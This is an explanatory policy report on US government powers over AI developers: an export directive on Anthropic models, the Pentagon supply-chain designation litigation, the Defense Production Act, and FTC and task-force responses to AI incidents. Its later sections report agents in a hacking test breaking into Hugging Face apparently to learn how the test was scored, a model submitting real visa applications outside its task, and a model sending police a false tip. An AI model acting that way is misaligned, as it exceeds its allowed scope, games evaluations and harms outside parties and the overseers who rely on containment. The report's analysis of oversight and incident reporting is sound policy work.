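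The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It was still there in late June, when supporters were urging senators to pass it (FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It is not known to have become law since, and it will lapse on January 3, 2027, if the Senate doesn't act.

The bill is awkward for the Commerce Department because BIS itself asked Congress to pass it. According to WilmerHale, BIS apparently assumed it needed a change in the law. A judge might reasonably ask why BIS wanted the power if it already had it. Courts usually give limited weight to bills that haven't passed, though, since lawmakers sometimes only want to remove doubt about an existing power.

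The bill would let BIS regulate remote access only to items that its regulations already cover, so the government would still have to show that a model like Fable 5 is one of them.

The president has other laws for dealing with foreigners, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act is the basis for the proposed identity checks on cloud customers and for sanctions that prohibit certain cloud services for Russia. But Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", and a model's written answers might qualify.

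### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic was able to offer its models again after changing Fable 5 and promising to work more closely with the government. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the behavior described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model.

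In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic. The company would:

- look for security risks in the models and fix them
- work with the government on standards for current and future releases
- tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic described its promises in more detail. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for government research and share its reports on malicious users with the government before publishing them.

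Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that he set no criteria for doing this and did not promise Anthropic advance notice, a hearing or an appeal. The full terms of the commitments are secret, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether Anthropic had broken them.

The government kept some influence even after the legal restriction ended. Lutnick no longer required a license for Mythos 5, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have it. The company may have wanted their advice, since it had planned from the start to limit access to the model, but it also knew that Lutnick could send another letter.

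Kessler made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing. A congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with the voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court. It was already fighting the administration over a Pentagon blacklisting and had more to gain from a quick settlement than from another lawsuit. One of its customers sued instead.

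Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada, so they would have lost access to Fable 5 even if Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek a temporary order blocking enforcement while the case continued, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

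Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export act and the emergency powers act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not recover the ground it lost to competitors during the shutdown. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried about the precedent, asking in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

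The case would have been hard to win even though many of Legion's arguments were good. The export act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had clearly gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that he had acted unreasonably. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

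Legion dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the restrictions (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). The judge never ruled on whether the letter was legal. A plaintiff that drops a case this early can normally sue again, but Legion has little reason to do so unless the government shuts off another model.

The case ended quickly, which points to a practical problem with challenging these letters. The government can impose a restriction in an afternoon and lift it before a court can consider the arguments. A customer can ask for an emergency order, but it would have to persuade a judge within days, probably without seeing the government's technical evidence.

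### What BIS has done since

BIS has not written a general rule on foreign access to AI models. In June 2026, the government restricted all foreign use of two models. In November, a BIS rule on chips also ended the government's only general control on model weights, the part of a model that export law fits best. That control had not been enforced.

The November rule could still affect a future dispute over models. According to the National Law Review, BIS claims that its October 2023 regulations already prohibited companies from using chips abroad to provide computing power to Chinese customers. If a court accepted this reading, the government could argue that existing law covers remote access to a model too. But the November rule applies only after a company exports a physical chip, and Anthropic's customers used a model on somebody else's computers, so a court could uphold the chip rule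 and still reject the Anthropic letter.

No other AI developer is publicly known to have received a similar letter about its models, but this is weak evidence that none has, because BIS sends these letters privately. The public learned about the June letter because Anthropic had to explain why two products suddenly disappeared. A developer with a restriction on an unreleased model would have less reason to announce it. The four House members asked Lutnick to say by June 26 whether he had sent, or planned to send, letters to other companies. No public reply is known.

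Mayer Brown suggests a more open method using 0Y521, a temporary BIS category for sensitive items not yet on the agency's regular control list. BIS could publish the technical features that make a model subject to export controls, and every developer could then check its own models against them. Officials would first have to decide on a threshold, and they would lose some freedom to treat companies differently. They would still need to show that letting a foreigner use a model is an export.

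## Can the government use contracts and defense powers to direct a developer?

The government can stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes. A September 2026 appeals court ruling also allows the Pentagon to forbid its contractors from using that developer's models in military work. Nobody has tested whether the government can order a developer to supply a model without limits on its use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened such an order in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic that was still in court when the export letter arrived in June.

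### Two limits that Anthropic kept

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won contracts, according to *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* (Tom's Hardware).

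Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

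In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On January 9, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

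Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The government did not dispute this account. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next afternoon, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He signed the formal papers on March 3. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, had just written the department's risk assessment. On March 4, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were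 "very close".

### What contractors may no longer do

Trump and Hegseth took four separate actions, and the courts have treated them differently.

| Action | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | A California judge ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | The same judge struck it down |
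| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | The same judge struck it down |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Congress wrote the first statute for the Pentagon alone, while the second, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to purchasing across the government, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. Companies challenge decisions under the second statute directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

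Under the surviving designation, an engineering firm can't use Claude to write software for a Pentagon contract. It can still use Claude for a commercial customer, as the D.C. Circuit noted in an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The harder cases involve other suppliers' tools that have Claude built in. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for such indirect uses before certifying compliance.

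Hegseth's post went much further. Taken literally, it would have made Amazon choose between renting computing power to Anthropic and selling cloud services to the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its influence over other companies rather than its own spending.

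### Why a California judge ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

Lin's first ground was the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing a company for its speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the sanctions, the government had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin thought the evidence suggested it would not have. The two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Private negotiations had stayed polite. Michael had written in his risk assessment that the danger grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

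She also found that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk.

The third ground was Lin's reading of § 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought this covered hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not a company arguing openly over contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to consider less drastic measures but only asserted that none were available. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while holding a different post and negotiating the contract.

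The government had also changed its explanation. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

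Lin decided that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked the authority to order every agency to drop a supplier, an argument the company based on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

In April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict. On September 25, they upheld the designation by a 2–1 vote.

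The result depended largely on the wording of § 4713. That section covers the risk that "any person", not just "an adversary" as in § 3252, will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, so the government had to show a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he concluded that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, regardless of its reasons.

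Katsas therefore relied more on Claude's training than on the contract. This matters because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract, whereas a model trained to refuse a request may refuse it in the middle of an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The California record describes one such case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

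Under the majority's reading, every major developer "manipulates" its products, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon must still find that the risk is significant and that it lacks a less intrusive way to reduce it, but the judges deferred heavily to Hegseth on both questions. They treated his procedural mistakes as harmless because they thought a proper process would not have changed his mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

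Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions does not pose this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

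The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Katsas himself had "no quarrel" with the California decision. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day over the same dispute, yet Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process, while the Washington majority found neither. The best explanation is that Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which contained the clearest evidence of a wish to punish.

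On October 13 Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case, with all its active judges if necessary. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

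By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rehear very few cases, but Katsas's reading is broad enough to give the other judges a reason to review this one.

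### Could the Defense Production Act force a developer to sell?

Hegseth's other threat rested on Title I of the Defense Production Act. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept a contract that promotes national defense and to perform it before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and might in theory use that power to ration chips.

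The Pentagon routinely uses the priority power to get parts and equipment on time. It marks a contract with a priority rating, and the supplier must schedule that contract ahead of unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Suppose a cloud company has promised a developer all 10,000 chips it will have free next month. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 4,000, the company must serve the Pentagon first, and the developer gets 6,000. The Act makes it a crime to willfully refuse a valid order, and it protects the company from liability for breaking its promise to the developer.

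A rated order for more Claude Gov, on Anthropic's usual terms, would be an ordinary use of this power. Hegseth wanted something different and could have asked for it in two ways.

He could have ordered the existing model without the usage limits. The government would argue that section 101 covers "any person he finds to be capable" of performing the contract, and that a supplier could defeat the law if it could attach any condition it liked. Anthropic would cite the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a supplier reject a rated order when the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic's two limits had been in its military terms from the start. The government might reply that terms of sale cover things like price and delivery, not what the buyer later does with the product. Either side could win. The Commerce Department could also try to rewrite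 the regulation, because the exception doesn't appear in the statute.

The second possibility was to order Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks, which would be much harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an installed one, rather than adjust it the way a software company sends out an update. The company could also claim that decisions about how a model answers are a form of expression, and that the First Amendment protects it from having to write what the government wants. Courts have accepted related arguments about computer code and social media feeds, but they haven't decided whether this protection covers AI models.

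The government can point to the Vietnam War, when it used the Act to buy Agent Orange from chemical companies and dictated the formula. The Supreme Court described those contracts in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), but it was deciding who should pay the companies' legal costs, not how far the government could go in demanding a changed product. Asking a company to mix herbicides it already makes is also a smaller demand than asking it to train a new model.

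Hegseth might have gained much from the first kind of order alone. The Pentagon already had Claude on its systems, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the contract. An order without usage limits would have removed the legal obstacle, but not any refusals that came from Claude's training.

Hegseth is not known to have issued either order. Lin treated his threat to invoke the Act as evidence against him, because invoking it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, and days later he called the company a danger. A department that needs a product badly enough to compel priority over other customers would not normally ban it the same week. Still, the two positions aren't completely contradictory, since a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

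Title I is also temporary. Congress renewed it in 2018 until September 30, 2025, and the extension in force during the February dispute was due to end on September 30, 2026. After that date, the government can place new rated orders or use the survey power in section 705 only if Congress has passed a further extension.

### Purchasing terms for every AI vendor

The government also sets general conditions for companies that sell it AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which makes purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them in an April 2025 memorandum not to let vendors train commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. OMB also wants contracts that make it easy to switch suppliers. A second memorandum, from December 2025, carries out Trump's order on "unbiased AI principles". Agencies must require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically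 neutral, and vendors must provide documents such as their acceptable use policy.

In March 2026, days after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, published a draft of a stronger clause. It would require vendors to license their AI for any lawful government purpose and would bar their systems from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies. The clause would extend Hegseth's January requirement to civilian agencies.

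These conditions apply directly only to what the government buys, not to products for the public. A developer can meet them with a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, or by changing the settings for one customer, which seems to be roughly how Anthropic resolved the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But separate versions cost money to train and test, so a small developer with one model and a large federal customer might train that model to the government's terms, and the public would then get the same model.

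### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. On this view, Congress and the courts determine what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a company that no one elected should not add its own rules. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

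Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander during an operation could reasonably see it as an unacceptable delay.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them. The department's best answer is that canceling its own contract would still leave Claude inside other contractors' products. That could justify telling those contractors which models they may use in military systems, as the surviving designation roughly does, but it could not justify Hegseth's ban on all business with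 Anthropic.

Clay Calvert of the conservative American Enterprise Institute also objects to officials making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media, in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026). Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full Washington court to rehear the case.

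Other suppliers have to consider the consequences of refusing a similar demand. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without prior findings or process. Her ruling gives a company some protection if officials punish it for speaking out. But if the Washington decision stands, a developer that trains its model to refuse a military task can lose its place in the Pentagon's supply chain even if it never speaks out.

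## What can the government do after AI systems break into outside networks?

The government can demand documents and testimony from the developer and sue it for unfair or deceptive conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation in 2026 after several developers' AI agents entered outside systems during testing. No federal law requires developers to report such incidents, so officials have depended largely on what developers and victims chose to disclose.

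### Who was affected, and who found out when

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into its systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

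| Developer and outside party | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 |
| Anthropic: four outside organizations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the first three on July 30 and the fourth in September |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it in late September |
| Anthropic: State Department visa site | May to August | Anthropic told the government and disclosed it in October |
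| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

Mascellino notes that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident by the end of September. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had "probed" the government websites, but Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the sites as hacked.

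The last two cases in the table were not break-ins in the usual sense. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. In the other case, a model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

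Police there criticized a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the last week or two. To shorten the rest, a developer has to search its records of what its agents did.

The research organization GovAI reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but GovAI adds that even the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation afterward.

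### What the FTC has asked for

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The FTC wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

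The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports. The agency sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them. The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both developers had used to analyze their incidents. As of early November, the FTC had announced no enforcement action and no date for the testimony. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

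These demands are compulsory. A company can ask the FTC to narrow one, but if it refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a federal judge to order it to comply.

### Could the FTC win a case?

The FTC would have to prove much more in court than it needs to send a subpoena. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it meets all of these conditions:

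- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- The benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

The closest precedents involve data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to sue a hotel company for unfairly weak security after hackers broke into its computers three times and stole payment details from hundreds of thousands of guests. The FTC could argue that a developer is similarly careless if it tests hacking agents without reliably separating them from the internet.

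But Wyndham's own customers lost their data. In the AI cases, the direct victims were mostly companies and public agencies, so the FTC would need to find consumers who were harmed, such as people whose personal information an agent exposed.

Deception may be easier to prove, and the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering it. If a developer advertised its agents as safely contained when it knew they had escaped, the FTC could sue without showing that anyone had lost money.

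The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It can get an order that lasts as long as 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The order has to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required reasonable security without explaining what the company had to do. An order to "keep agents under control" would probably fail for the same reason.

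FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks companies should answer for the harm their systems cause. He says the records of the incidents showed agents following instructions, not acting on their own. METR gave a somewhat different account of the Hugging Face attack in August. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Both could be right if OpenAI set the goal and its agents chose an attack nobody had asked for. A court would then have to decide how far a developer is responsible for the methods its agents choose, which is a harder question than Ferguson's description suggests.

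Criminal charges would be even harder to bring. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If no employee meant an agent to enter Hugging Face, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. The Justice Department created an AI task force on November 5, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who manipulate American AI.

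Some states have gone further. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed a dangerous product without adequate safety measures. Arizona's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies after what she called an apparent intrusion into banks by uncontrolled agents, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. She has not charged anyone.

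### What the companies promised Trump

On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

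The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure they don't enter technical systems in unintended ways
2. have an internal team check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
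4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls, receiving the teams' and auditors' reports and making sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

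Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method. One auditor might try to break out of a company's test environment while another only reads its written procedures, and both could report that the controls work. The companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, so it is too early to judge the accord by its audits.

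The FTC could give these promises some indirect force. It has sued companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary program for transferring personal data from Europe. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could call that deceptive. It would have more trouble with the December promise of board reviews, because a company that fails to meet a goal hasn't necessarily lied about it.

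### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They are to review how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and to recommend better ways to respond, including under existing laws, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

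The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and on the government's role, is due within 120 days. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the first formal meeting on October 15, when the group adopted its charter, which would make the deadline February 12.

At that meeting the leaders asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on AI risks, including the control of models. They also put Michael in charge of designing a system for developers to report incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules. No draft of the main report or of Michael's system is public.

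The choice of task force leaders could make developers less willing to report what went wrong. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Michael wrote the risk assessment behind Anthropic's Pentagon blacklisting. An engineer who speaks frankly to the task force might reasonably worry about who else will see the account. Clayton wants the conversation between companies and the government to be "candid and comprehensive", but the task force has not announced any limit on how agencies may use what developers tell it.

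### Does a developer have to report an incident?

The task force has told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate late notification, but a task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing it. Clayton said on October 17 that the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), which suggests that developers did not already have a general duty to report.

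The government could probably require some reports without a new law. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions in writing or file special or annual reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. The FTC used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. In October 2026 it sent similar orders on pricing and pay to nine companies and gave them 45 days to answer, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

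The FTC could use Section 6(b) to order every main frontier developer to list its incidents. Identical questions to ten or more companies normally need approval from the White House budget office, but there are fewer than ten main developers. These orders are better suited to finding out about past incidents than to getting an urgent warning, and the FTC would need specialists to understand the answers.

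For now, the government relies on voluntary guidance, mainly the ten practices for handling AI agent incidents that NIST, the NSA and a third agency published on October 16. According to National Law Review, the guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an outside attacker tricked the agent into taking it.

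This definition covers more than hacking. It can include unauthorized messages to outsiders, so it probably covers the false police tip, even though Anthropic's model had not broken into anything. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. They recommend tamper-resistant logs, an investigation of the root cause and stronger controls before a system resumes work. These recommendations are much more specific than the accord, and the FTC could borrow them if it had to write an order that would survive the objection in the LabMD case.

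### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would change

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 25, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to cover. Their developers would have to report certain events within seven days of learning, or reasonably believing, that they had happened. These include attempts by a model to evade human control, thefts of model weights and the discovery of dangerous capabilities.

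OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 27 if the law had been in force and had covered its model. If the report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the department would then have had 48 hours to tell congressional leaders. Otherwise, it would have had 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that filed 60 days late could owe up to $120 million. But the reporting period doesn't begin until the developer knows or believes that an incident has happened, so a company that seldom checks its logs could lawfully go months without reporting one.

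There is also an exception for testing. A developer would not have to report a model's attempts to evade control if a test designed to elicit them was their only cause, the model was not in commercial use, and the attempts did not indicate how it would act in commercial use. OpenAI could have argued that the exception applied because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The better reading is that the exception does not cover an attack on a real company, because the test was meant to produce hacking only inside the test environment. Congress could settle this by denying the exception whenever an agent affects an outside system.

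The bill may not cover the visa applications, because Anthropic's model made a mistake with a public form and doesn't seem to have been resisting control or seeking unauthorized access. The October guidance covers this kind of error more clearly, although the Commerce Department could add it to the bill's list by regulation if it posed a serious enough risk.

Moran also tried to ease developers' fear of incriminating themselves. Courts and agencies could not use a report against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The FTC could still sue over the underlying incident with evidence it found independently. Agencies could also use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and the Commerce Department might try to justify another export letter on those grounds. Even with these exceptions, developers would have more protection than they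 do now when they report voluntarily.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and gained two Democratic cosponsors in August, according to PolicyRisk, which listed no floor votes at that point. Nothing suggests that it has passed since, and it will lapse when this Congress ends.

Congress has other proposals. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary program and a national database. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have drafted a broader bill with incident reporting and independent audits, but it would also block state laws on model development for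 three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

### Are voluntary reports enough?

The administration's main argument against new rules is competition with China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and officials warn that the United States could lose its lead under heavy regulation (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). This is a serious argument against making developers wait for permission to release a model, but a much weaker one against making them report an incident within a week, because they can keep working while someone writes the report.

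A better argument for voluntary reporting is that companies may investigate themselves less thoroughly if every discovery creates legal trouble. Voluntary reporting has produced some information. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. GovAI thinks such investigations provided useful lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions. The companies also paused some work and held back models.

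The government can do little to check whether these disclosures are complete. Anthropic has more entries in the table than OpenAI, which could mean that its agents misbehave more often or that it searched its logs more carefully. A developer with no entries may have excellent controls or may not have looked for incidents. An outside auditor with access to the logs could determine which explanation is right, but under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board, and there is no promise to publish the findings or send them to the government.

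## Who decides whether a data center gets a grid connection?

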